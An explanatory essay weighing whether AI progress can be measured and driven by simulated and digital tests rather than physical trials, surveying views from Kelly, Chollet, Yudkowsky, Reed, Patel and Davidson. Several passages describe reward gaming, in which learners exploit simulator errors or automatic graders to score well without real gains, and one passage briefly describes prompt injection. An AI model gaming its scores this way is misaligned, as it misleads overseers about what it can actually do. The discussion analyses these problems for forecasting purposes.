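# Whether AI Progress Can Be Measured and Driven in Simulation Instead of Physical-World Trials

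## What is being asked, and the kinds of feedback an AI developer can use

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) by testing systems and acting on the results. Some tests happen in the physical world, such as seeing whether a robot drops a cup or a patient gets better, and these take as long as the physical process does. Others happen inside computers, where one program can run thousands of them at once. Forecasters disagree about how far AI can advance on computer tests alone. The answer matters most if AI systems come to do most AI research, because slow physical tests could then be the main limit on the pace of progress.

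A company that has just trained a new model wants to know whether it is more capable than the last one, and how to make the next one better. A few hundred well-chosen tasks may be enough to measure what a finished model can do, but improving a model with current training methods can take millions of attempts at tasks. The same tests often serve both purposes, but a test setting can be accurate enough to rank two finished models and still be a poor place to train a third.

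OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of the company's own work, describes both jobs. Its researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge the model's performance, build the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. A company that cannot tell real improvements from spurious ones will merge the wrong ideas, however quickly it generates new ones.

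*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability. Efficiency gains are easy to measure because a researcher can fix a level of performance and count the computing power needed to reach it. For image recognition, the computing power needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Capability has no such unit, so nobody can quantify the progress OpenAI made when it turned an earlier model, GPT-3.5, into ChatGPT by modifying it to hold a useful conversation.

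### How a model learns from a score

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of the agent's past observations and actions, and the task g. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a consequence and a score, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Zhu defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected total score across many environments and tasks.

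All of this requires a score that somebody can compute. Reinforcement learning has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. It works less readily where nobody can define success precisely or where feedback takes a long time to arrive, as in choosing what to research next, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So moving a task onto a computer does not by itself make the feedback fast. A simulation might run through ten years of a company's operations in an afternoon, but its designers might still disagree about whether the manager did well.

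A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. The best-known benchmark-based measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. In METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled about every four months. But benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by the benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's. Part of that difference may come from internal tasks that were impossible as posed, which benchmark designers weed out. Even so, a ratio that large is a reason not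 to treat a benchmark score as a measure of performance on ordinary work.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Using a benchmark for reinforcement learning makes its score a target, so if some behaviour raises the score without doing the job, the model will tend to learn it.

### Four sources of feedback and what they cost in time

A digital task takes place entirely on a computer, so doing it there is not a simulation. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program accepts or rejects it, and no test in the physical world could change the result. Much of AI research is digital in this sense. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Chess is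 also digital, since a legal game played inside a program is a real game of chess. AlphaZero mastered it in four hours of training. Digital feedback still takes computing time. Forethought's 2025 report counts the months needed to train each new generation of AI among the main obstacles to very fast progress.

A simulated environment is a computer program that stands in for some other setting, taking an agent's actions and returning their consequences. Engineers can have a simulated four-legged robot practise walking over rubble before they risk a real one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators that run thousands of such robots at once on graphics chips, faster than real time. Simulation requires computing power and the labour of building the simulator.

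In many simulators, people write the physics by hand. A learned simulator, which many researchers call a world model, is a neural network trained on recorded data to predict what follows an action. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a system called Dreamer, which fits a world model to real experience, uses it to generate imagined sequences of events, and then trains its policy only on those sequences. A modest amount of real experience therefore yields much more practice, but the accuracy of the model's predictions limits the quality of that practice.

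The developer can also learn from recordings of the real world, such as driving logs, medical records, and video of people at work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calculates that, for a single occupation, 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months would produce about 300 years of experience. Recording happens in real time, but many people can record at once, and a developer can replay the result as often as it likes. A recording shows only the consequences of the actions people took, so finding out what a different action would do requires either a simulator that predicts the outcome or a real attempt. Zhu also distinguishes passive video from recordings that log each action next to its result. Video is far easier to collect, but the learner has to infer what the person did.

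The last source of feedback is the physical-world trial, a test in which real matter, organisms or people determine the outcome in real time. For example, a robot might learn to stack cups on a real table. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that a program can instantly reset a virtual scene but not a real one, so someone or something must pick up the cups after each failure. Running many trials side by side gives more data per month but does not shorten any single trial. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the extreme case, in which an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which anti-ageing medicines work. Enrolling more patients would make the answer more precise but would not bring it much closer.

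How much feedback a developer needs depends on two properties of the learner. Sample efficiency is how little experience it needs to acquire a skill. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, as Transformer notes, while Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more driving to train its cars. Transfer is how much learning on one set of tasks helps with different ones. In the limiting case, called zero-shot, the system performs a task without any training or worked examples for it. Forethought's 2026 essay distinguishes trained networks from the learning algorithms that produce them. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the algorithm that produced it can also master Go if it gets Go games to learn from. Evidence that trained networks transfer badly is therefore weak evidence about how well learning algorithms transfer.

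### What it takes to trust a simulated result

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in simulation and how it performs in the setting simulated. Aljalbout and colleagues define it for a given policy π as

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the total score the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. (They call this the performance gap, and reserve "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments themselves.) If a simulated gripper picks up 95 objects in 100 and the real one picks up 60, the gap is 35 points. The two quantities can come apart. No simulator matches reality exactly, and Aljalbout and colleagues stress that none has to, because a policy that tolerates the differences will carry over anyway. A small mismatch can also do great damage if the policy comes to depend on it.

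Training tends to produce that dependence. A learner exploits a simulator when it uses the simulator's errors to score well there while doing worse in reality, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that if a learned simulator wrongly attaches a large reward to some action, a policy trained inside it will choose that action.

Engineers who build simulations have long distinguished verification from validation. Verification checks whether the program correctly computes the model its designers intended. *Model Verification and Validation Methods*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, phrases this as "Is the model coded right?" Validation checks whether the model matches the world closely enough for a stated purpose. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) makes this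 test quantitative by requiring the real quantity to lie within some tolerance of the predicted one, with the tolerance set by the intended use. A driving simulator might therefore be valid for testing whether a car stays in its lane but not for testing how pedestrians react to it.

Verification can happen entirely inside a computer, but validation requires comparing the model with something outside it. Old recordings can often take the place of a new experiment, provided they cover the conditions in which the developer means to use the simulator. A system that is learning to do things nobody has done before will tend to move outside the conditions the recordings cover. Digital tasks avoid this problem when a score is used only to measure ability at the task itself, but not when someone treats a score on coding problems as evidence of ability to run a laboratory.

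### Why forecasters care

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing much more hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this loop with computing power held constant. In the model, better AI supplies more cognitive labour for AI research, which produces better software and therefore better AI. The loop speeds up or dies out depending on whether the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, and on how much research can achieve with a fixed supply of computing power for experiments.

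In November 2026 METR reported that AI might be speeding up AI progress at the developer Anthropic by a factor of about two. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), one of the loop's main theorists, took this as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is nearer, and as moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could plausibly slow progress.

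Forethought's 2025 report raises the concerns that dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone had prepared safeguards, and that many proposed regulations track computer hardware, which barely changes in this scenario. Both concerns depend on the loop being able to run without waiting for the outside world. If progress requires real-world feedback, it can go only as fast as deployment and experiments allow, and governments would see much of it coming as cars appeared on the roads and medicines went through trials. Otherwise, most of the advance could happen inside data centres within months.

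### Three strengths of the claim

In debates about AI progress, "simulation" usually covers digital tasks as well as simulated environments. The claim that it can replace real-world interaction comes in three strengths.

The strong claim is that a developer could measure and produce every important gain using only computer-based feedback, without any new contact with the physical world. A single important capability that needs physical trials would refute this claim, so it is useful mainly for marking one end of the range of positions.

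The middle claim is that computer-based feedback is enough with a small amount of real checking. Forethought's 2026 essay defends a version of this. AI researchers would develop a learning algorithm on some digital tasks, test whether it transfers to other digital tasks and a few real ones, and repeat until it did. They would use the real tasks to measure progress and the digital ones to produce it. But the essay applies this method only to the learning algorithm. The finished algorithm would still need real data to learn actual occupations, and having 1,000 people wear cameras for every job is a lot of real-world data collection, even if it takes only four months. Anyone who holds the middle claim has to say what the amount of real checking is small relative to, and whether it stays small as the number of skills grows.

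The narrow claim is that computer-based feedback is enough only where people know the rules completely, as in chess or formal proof. Elsewhere, developers could use a simulation to choose what to try, but they would need physical trials to find out whether it works. Software is a borderline case because the computer follows known rules, but nobody has written down everything the users want, so a program can pass all its tests and still not do what they want.

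## The view that the physical world sets the pace

The technology writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His *Thinkism* attacks a story that some believers in runaway AI told about the first days after a machine overtakes people. Within hours, the machine absorbs the internet's spare computing power and works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building better devices. Kelly agrees that machines will probably become smarter than people, but he thinks those who tell this story confuse intelligence with work.

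Nobody could discover how a cell ages by reading all the published research, because it lacks the data needed to identify the right hypothesis. Those data have to come from experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expects scientists to eventually simulate atoms and cells much faster than the real ones operate, but they will still have to test each model against real atoms or cells, which takes what he calls "calendar time".

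This testing, called validation, slows research less the more often scientists can reuse a model once they trust it. A laboratory might spend three years confirming that a simulated liver cell predicts which compounds are poisonous, then screen a million compounds in a week. It would not need to repeat the three years of work, provided the new compounds resembled the tested ones. So Kelly's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will find cures in an afternoon, but it does little to show whether a cure that would have taken 50 years will now take 40 or five. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up discovery, perhaps a great deal, but offers no figure.

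### Intelligence and its surroundings

In Kelly's account, the machine becomes brilliant and then runs short of data. In 2017 François Chollet, creator of the neural-network library Keras, doubted that a machine could become brilliant in isolation at all. He started from the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method does better than random guessing when averaged across all possible problems. He argued that every intelligence must therefore be specialised, as an octopus's is for life as an octopus. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations of hands, a mouth and a moving head. He added that children who grow up in the wild, away from human culture, cannot pick up language when they return. Chollet concluded that a mind can grow only together with its body and environment. He compared improving the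 brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt in the hope of producing more goods.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to universes in which the past is no guide to the future, and we do not live in one of those. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

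(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the estimate from Laplace's rule will probably be near three quarters after a dozen flips and close to 73% after a couple of hundred. A predictor with 73% built in does slightly better at the start but fails on coins with a different bias. People are more general than Laplace's rule because they also notice patterns, such as a repeating sequence of heads, tails, tails. In a regular world, some learners are more general than others. For example, humans can work on the Moon even though they didn't evolve to live there, while an octopus cannot.

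Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that any mind needs some experience of a new setting, but sees no reason it should need much. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, the need for experience would hardly matter. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with no human games of Go and surpassed centuries of human play after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no sharp distinction between learning Go and learning to reason or do science.

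The coin example also shows a limit of this reply. Before the first flip, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half for any coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, no predictor using only the flips can beat the rule on average, so anyone who wants to learn the coin's 73% bias has to watch many flips at whatever speed they come. AlphaGo Zero could produce its own evidence as fast as its computers allowed, because Go, like chess, is a digital task. Yudkowsky is right that "some experience is necessary" does not imply "progress will be slow", but how much experience each field requires, and how quickly anyone can get it, remains open.

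### Learning inside real organisations

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that AI will gain experience slowly in most useful work. He debates this with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). One of their examples is an AI agent that books travel. It encounters unusual cases, such as a ticket in a maiden name, only by booking trips for real people. Engineers could write code for each case, but Narayanan expects that AI will be able to learn them instead, though often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. The developer has to wait for the cases to turn up, and few customers want the agent to make its mistakes on their trips.

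The consequences of those mistakes matter to Narayanan as much as the difficulty of collecting data. AI research tools, which search the web and write a report, became useful sooner than shopping agents because their mistakes waste a reader's time rather than a buyer's money. Narayanan uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a model can do sometimes and what it does reliably. Small error rates add up over a long task, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps in a row only about 60% of the time. Narayanan recalls that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, people expected working agents within a week because they thought capability was the only obstacle.

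Cotra suspects that most of the gap exists because current models are poor at two skills, noticing and correcting their own errors and learning without huge amounts of data. If practice on games and code brought both skills up to human level, the developer might not need to build reliability separately for each occupation. As an illustration, Cotra suggests that ten million attempts at video games might cut the number of real cases an AI needs to become a lawyer from ten million to 10,000. The speed limit depends heavily on the size of this reduction, which nobody has measured. Narayanan does not claim that a slow path is logically necessary, and accepts that convincing simulations, or strong transfer from games to open-ended work, would count against the speed limit.

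### Missing data and missing judgement

Reed (2026) makes the fullest argument for this view in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed disputes the expectation that once AI can do all AI research, a data centre with little connection to the rest of the economy would soon produce a system better than people at everything. Reed warns that some of the paper's claims are bombastic, but the premises are distinct enough to examine one at a time.

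Reed begins with the premise that skill needs practice. AI abilities are very uneven. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. AI companies also add skills piece by piece. Mechanize, which sells training environments, describes one engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes one failure in a leading model. Reed reasons that nobody would pay for this if practice in one area freely improved skill in others. The evidence is indirect, and Reed allows that reinforcement learning may generalise better than Mechanize's description implies.

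Reed also claims that no record exists of most tasks being done. The internet holds plenty of writing about running companies and winning elections, but almost no step-by-step records of anyone doing so. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the program. For most other work, Reed says, training on the internet is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. To show how much such records matter, Reed imagines trying to build AI coders in a world that had never had an internet, and guesses that it would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. In Reed's view, most occupations today lack records in the same way that coding would in that world.

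For work that people do with their hands or on a screen, a company could create the missing records fairly quickly, for example by recording people at work for four months, as Forethought suggests. Reed anticipates this and replies that a company running factories full of camera-wearing workers is taking part in the real economy, which would still limit its speed. That is true, but spending four months on each occupation, with many occupations recorded at the same time, would limit the company much less than waiting for businesses to adopt AI.

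Reed adds that better sample efficiency cannot help where there are no data. A learner that needs a thousandth as much experience still learns nothing if it has none, just as Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half before the first coin flip. Reed also doubts that learning algorithms have improved as much as enthusiasts suppose, citing the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the gains in intelligence per unit of computation to better data.

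On simulation, Reed argues that an AI isolated in a data centre could not tell whether it had improved. If a model tried to make its successor better at becoming president of the United States, and could measure this only with a test of presidential skill, the successor's score might rise while its chances with real voters stayed the same. Reed cites coding, where automatic graders accept many submissions that human maintainers would reject. Reed concludes from Goodhart's law that the isolated AI would keep improving on its own tests and mistake this for progress towards superintelligence, hence the essay's title.

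The last premise, which Reed takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that market data do not exist until people act. Whether a product is good depends on the choices of millions of buyers, and until they choose, a simulator has nothing to copy, however intelligent it is. Reed compares this to preparing for weeks for Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours, only for the plan to fail about five minutes in. But human founders also launch products without knowing what buyers will want. Even if no simulation of customers can supply this data, an AI that is equally ignorant could still be better at business than any of them.

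Most of these premises concern missing data, which alone does not show that deployment will be slow. Suppose no records exist for sales, diplomacy or drone design. An isolated data centre would then contain no expert salesman or diplomat, but it might contain a much better learning algorithm that could learn to sell within days of meeting its first customers, so deployment would be necessary but short. Reed considers this possibility but rejects it, arguing that AI researchers in a data centre would lack the varied real problems needed to tell a better learning algorithm from a worse one.

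The claim that deployment sets the pace therefore depends on a lack of judgement, in particular on researchers being unable to judge learning algorithms without the outside world. This is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers can find out which of two algorithms learns faster without an event like a presidential election, provided they have tasks that neither algorithm has seen and some reason to think that the faster learner on those tasks will also be faster elsewhere. Digital tasks might be enough, or they might be too similar to one another. Reed offers an intuition on this point but no measurements.

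Building an accurate simulator to supply the missing practice takes a lot of real-world data, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. Lee thinks people who expect a singularity learned the wrong lesson from chess, where programs kept improving long after one beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. A chess program needs no data about the world because the rules of chess are complete, but a simulated hospital needs records from real hospitals. Developers would therefore face the shortage that Reed describes when they built the simulator. The severity of this problem varies by field. Engineers can write most of a walking robot's simulator from known mechanics and measure only details such as friction, but nobody has equations that predict what shoppers will do. A simulator that takes a lot of data to build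 can still be worthwhile if developers reuse it enough.

### How Patel's view changed

Reed credits an earlier version of the deployment argument to Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast. In a June 2025 essay on the podcast's site, Patel identified the main obstacle as the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from a job while doing it. He argued that models could do many office tasks tolerably well but could not build up the context that makes an employee useful, and that more training data would not change that. Once somebody solved continual learning, copies of an AI would spread through the economy, each learning a different job, in what Patel called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Patel offered this as a possibility that would remain even if AI could not rapidly build its own successors, though Reed presents it as something Patel thought necessary.

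Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, used the same point against the AI companies, which were paying suppliers for environments that trained models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this money was wasted if models would soon learn on the job, and that if they would not, human-like AI was not close. Patel also expected learning from deployment to bring diminishing returns. In an example from the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 would learn less. If so, the real-world stage might need thousands of working copies rather than millions, which would make it shorter.

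Patel (2026) changed position on the timing in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The main reason is that in about two years, AI went from failing at school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Patel grants that AI has shown little sign of asking deep new questions, but argues that AI research hardly needs them, because a company can find out which training recipe works by trying recipes and measuring the results. Anthropic has already reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under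 1% in February.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still believes that models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor. In June 2025 Patel described AI gaining broad ability through copies that learn different jobs by doing them. Patel now expects AI researchers to develop the missing abilities by improving scores that a computer can calculate, such as a model's error in predicting text that it did not see in training, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how fast a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

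Cindy Wu, a critic of Patel's view, had objected that most of the work is in defining a score that a model cannot game, which is close to Reed's worry about judgement. Patel replies with two past cases. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for general text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models are now useful in many other fields. In both cases, a method that succeeded on narrow tests went on to work widely. Reed has no comparable examples for the other side, though people remember Patel's examples because they succeeded.

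Reed and Patel draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same finding about data. Patel paid for a study by Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Han found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Reed takes results like this as evidence that progress depends on data the companies will have to go out and get. Patel notes that the datasets improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, meaning text that a program generates, and that AI researchers can do both without expertise in any other field. Han's study used public datasets, so it supports Patel on general text prediction, but it does not show that filtering or synthetic data can supply practice at a job nobody has recorded.

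The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research leaves the same gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR's findings at Anthropic concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress mostly doubt a later step, from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that matches top experts in virtually all cognitive work, because that step may have to wait for data from other fields. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not studied it closely. Patel extrapolates from earlier models instead, arguing that if AI researchers fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, the result should be a system with roughly human breadth. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at almost everything, but between the two OpenAI was also selling its models to the public and seeing how people used them, so the comparison cannot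 show how much of the improvement would have come from research alone.

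## The view that simulated and digital tests are enough for most of the way

An agent that learns how its surroundings work and then acts well in them is intelligent, whether those surroundings are physical or simulated. If so, a developer could raise minds in simulated universes and test them there, without waiting for cells to divide or shoppers to make decisions. This objection to the speed limit is compatible with Chollet's claim that a mind needs a body and an environment, because a simulated mind could have a simulated body and environment.

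People argued about this on internet forums long before ChatGPT. One participant called the need for a real environment a fallacy, because virtual worlds already contain plenty of complexity and hard problems, such as the game of Go. An opponent replied that in some mathematically possible worlds, no agent with realistic computing power can beat chance unless it keeps interacting with its surroundings. For example, future events might depend on a code too hard to break, with the key revealed piece by piece as the agent acts. Even a cleverer agent would have to wait for the key. The opponent suspected, without much confidence, that our world is like this. If so, nobody can learn about our world by thought alone, but a mind could still learn how to learn in a virtual world, where it can interact as fast as the computer runs.

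*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), an essay about making AI safe, gives a detailed design for a simulated test world. Small societies of agents would grow up, learn and compete in it while human judges scored how far each agent served the others' interests. In the last test, the most powerful agent would choose between dying to revive all the others and ruling the world without them. The agents would never find out about the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. But the developers would keep the designs that scored well, which would bring back some pressure towards agents that please the judges.

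The essay's case for simulation applies to capability as well as safety. It attributes past progress in vision, speech and games to shared test environments that grew more general, a trend that might continue up to human-level AI. It also notes that engineers already test nuclear weapons and cars in simulation. But weapons designers can check their simulations against records of real explosions, and carmakers still run crash tests on real cars.

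Simulated upbringing might also be slow. The essay estimates that 1,000 high-end graphics chips could run 100 to 1,000 human-level agents at real-time speed or faster, but only if the agents shared most of their skills and memories. It considers a large speed-up of any single brain-sized mind unlikely. These estimates are for 2022 hardware, but they suggest that a simulation containing minds would not automatically run faster than real time.

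Another limit of simulation is that an AI could learn very well in a simulated universe and still know little about our world. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, an older forum post, proposes raising AIs that believe they are human. It suggests altering their world to keep them from suspecting otherwise, for example by making its computers weaker than ours, but concedes that too many changes would make the AIs less useful for developing technology. An AI raised under altered laws of nature could be as intelligent as any other, but its discoveries would be about those laws rather than ours.

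*Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly, argues that people overestimate how much that learner would need to see. Ancient civilisations had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, yet the first recorded flight came in 1783. In one experiment, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits of information. The post suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from 1,000. The Napoleon example is weaker than it looks, because the participants had already seen thousands of faces and probably several portraits of Napoleon. They needed so little new information because of this prior knowledge, and a mind from a simulated universe would have much less of it.

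### The "AGI gym" and its ceiling

A less ambitious design replaces the simulated universe with a large collection of tasks. In a later forum debate, one participant proposed a "gym" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do roughly any intellectual task people can. A program would grade every task, and people would attempt the same tasks for comparison. Even the best people would fall short of full marks, and each task would have so many variants that memorising answers would not help. The overall score would give extra weight to zero-shot tasks that combine several fields. One task would be to design a better AI for the gym, so that good designs would produce AIs that were better at designing.

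The same participant pointed out that improvement would stop once the AI had solved every task in the gym. This follows from how reinforcement learning works. In many current methods, a model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above average. If the score is pass or fail and the model passes with probability p, the variance of its scores, a measure of how much they differ from one another, is

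p(1 − p).

The variance of a pass/fail score is 0.25 when the model passes half the time, about 0.01 when it passes 99% of the time, and zero when it always passes. When every attempt gets the same score, training has no better attempts to reinforce. Tasks the model never passes are equally useless, so a gym needs a steady supply of tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

Another participant replied that human researchers already deal with this by writing harder tasks, and that an AI as good as those researchers could do the same. In some games, the difficulty also rises automatically as the program improves. A Go program that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of its own strength, which is how AlphaZero far surpassed human players.

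The proposer's stronger point was that people write the programs that grade each attempt, so the gym can reward only what those people know how to recognise. The gym had no automatic test of skill at deceiving people, for example, so the proposer did not expect a system trained there to be much good at it. Developers can make an equation harder without learning anything new about the world, but they need to know about patients to write a fair test of whether a nurse has calmed one.

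Companies now build parts of such a gym commercially, but expertise is scarce even for digital tasks. Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that a shortage of experts is delaying the construction of training environments. His company builds environments in which models learn to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in the text a model reads. Designing the tasks requires people skilled at such attacks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre thinks this could change eventually, but warns that anyone who rushes the work now will produce "slop".

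### Finding a better way to learn

In Tom Davidson's Forethought essay of September 2026, the gym has to do much less. It would only have to produce a better learning algorithm, which would then learn actual jobs from real data.

Davidson argues that a learning algorithm usually carries over to a new field, as with chess and Go, even when a trained network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not. A physicist cannot simply start practising medicine, but the same human capacity to learn can produce a physicist or a doctor. Similarly, the transformer later worked for audio and robot control. Davidson limits this claim to algorithms that do not look highly specialised to the field in which researchers developed them.

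Present algorithms fall well short of what the plan needs. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought puts the number of tokens (fragments of text) that today's language models learn from at roughly 100,000 to a million times what a person ever processes. Davidson sees four ways to close the gap:

- improve the algorithms that train a network from scratch, though it is unclear how much these have improved for language models so far;
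- improve in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from material in its input while its weights stay fixed;
- have AI turn a small amount of real data into a large amount of synthetic practice, since what matters is how much *real* experience the system needs;
- search for an entirely new approach.

In-context learning, which Davidson thinks is likely to work, complicates the argument. The weights would contain a general procedure for learning, and the network's temporary activity would hold what it had just learned. But the procedure would be part of a trained network, and Davidson accepts that trained networks generalise badly. A network that learned how to learn by training on code and games might be slow to learn from patients. The transformer's record is therefore better evidence for a new training algorithm than for a learning procedure stored in weights.

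Forethought suggests starting the loop of developing and testing algorithms with coding and mathematics, then measuring how quickly the algorithm learns very different digital tasks, such as general computer use, the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and complicated government IT systems. Davidson considers success across such different tasks strong evidence that the algorithm would also manage "the one further step" to real-world work.

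This plan has a difficulty at the start, because the AI researchers doing the search would themselves be slow learners that need thousands of examples. Davidson expects AI to match human researchers by studying millions of human-written posts and billions of lines of code about current methods. When AI invents a new method, no such material will exist, and a few papers about the method will not teach the AI researchers much. Davidson thinks AI can write the missing material itself, which would slow the search but not stop it. Tom Reed is less hopeful, and told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weak on new paradigms in particular.

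A reader commenting on the Forethought newsletter agrees that learning algorithms generalise further than trained models, but thinks a self-accelerating loop may be impossible until AI learns from about as little data as people do. Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, has to keep up with a field that is always changing, and a slow learner's taste would fall behind. If the reader is right, the loop could not start without the kind of more efficient learning algorithm it was meant to produce. Human researchers would then have to find much of that algorithm, or AI would have to make up for poor taste by trying far more ideas.

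### The comparison with evolution

Davidson's most striking evidence is human learning. According to the Forethought essay, evolution shaped the human learning algorithm to make people better at hunting on the savanna, without selecting for its use anywhere else. People nevertheless used it to learn reading, abstract mathematics and every job in a modern economy. An AI company would have large advantages over evolution, because it could aim for transfer deliberately, measure it, and revise the algorithm after each failure. Davidson reasons that such a company should therefore be able to produce a general learner, since evolution produced one without selecting for generality.

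Four months earlier, Reed had used the same history to argue the opposite. Human learning evolved on a varied set of real problems, and Reed doubts that anyone could produce an excellent learning algorithm without one. Life on the savanna was narrow compared with a modern economy, but it included weather, injury, rivals, children and unpredictable prey. Mistakes could have consequences years later, and nobody could go back and try again. Humans later applied the learning ability that evolved there to mathematics, where feedback is cleaner, whereas Davidson's argument requires an algorithm to transfer from clean feedback to messier settings.

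The comparison also relies on a single success. Evolution shaped the brains of many hunting animals, but only one species learned algebra, so a hard life in the physical world does not reliably produce a general learner. This is only weak evidence, since evolution had no goal of producing one. Human history shows that a learning algorithm can work far outside the conditions that shaped it, but not how varied those conditions need to be. A company that can measure transfer might need less variety than evolution had.

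### From digital tasks to physical ones

Whether digital success predicts physical success depends on what digital tasks have in common. A simple model makes the problem clearer. Suppose an algorithm's score for learning digital task number i is

S_i = g + c + e_i,

where g is its general ability to learn, c is an advantage it has on digital tasks and nowhere else, and e_i is the effect of luck and the quirks of that one task. Over many tasks the quirks tend to cancel, so the average score approaches g + c. Testing the algorithm on 1,000 more digital tasks would measure that sum more precisely, but it would not reveal how much of the sum is c. If researchers keep whichever algorithm has the highest average, they will select for both. This is Goodhart's law again, and it applies to learning algorithms as much as to the networks they train.

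The advantage c could be large because many digital tasks give fast, clean and repeatable feedback. An algorithm might learn by returning to the same situation 1,000 times, trying something different each time and comparing the results. That would work for code, accounting software and a private copy of an online game. A nurse cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, and may not find out whether the treatment helped until months later, if ever.

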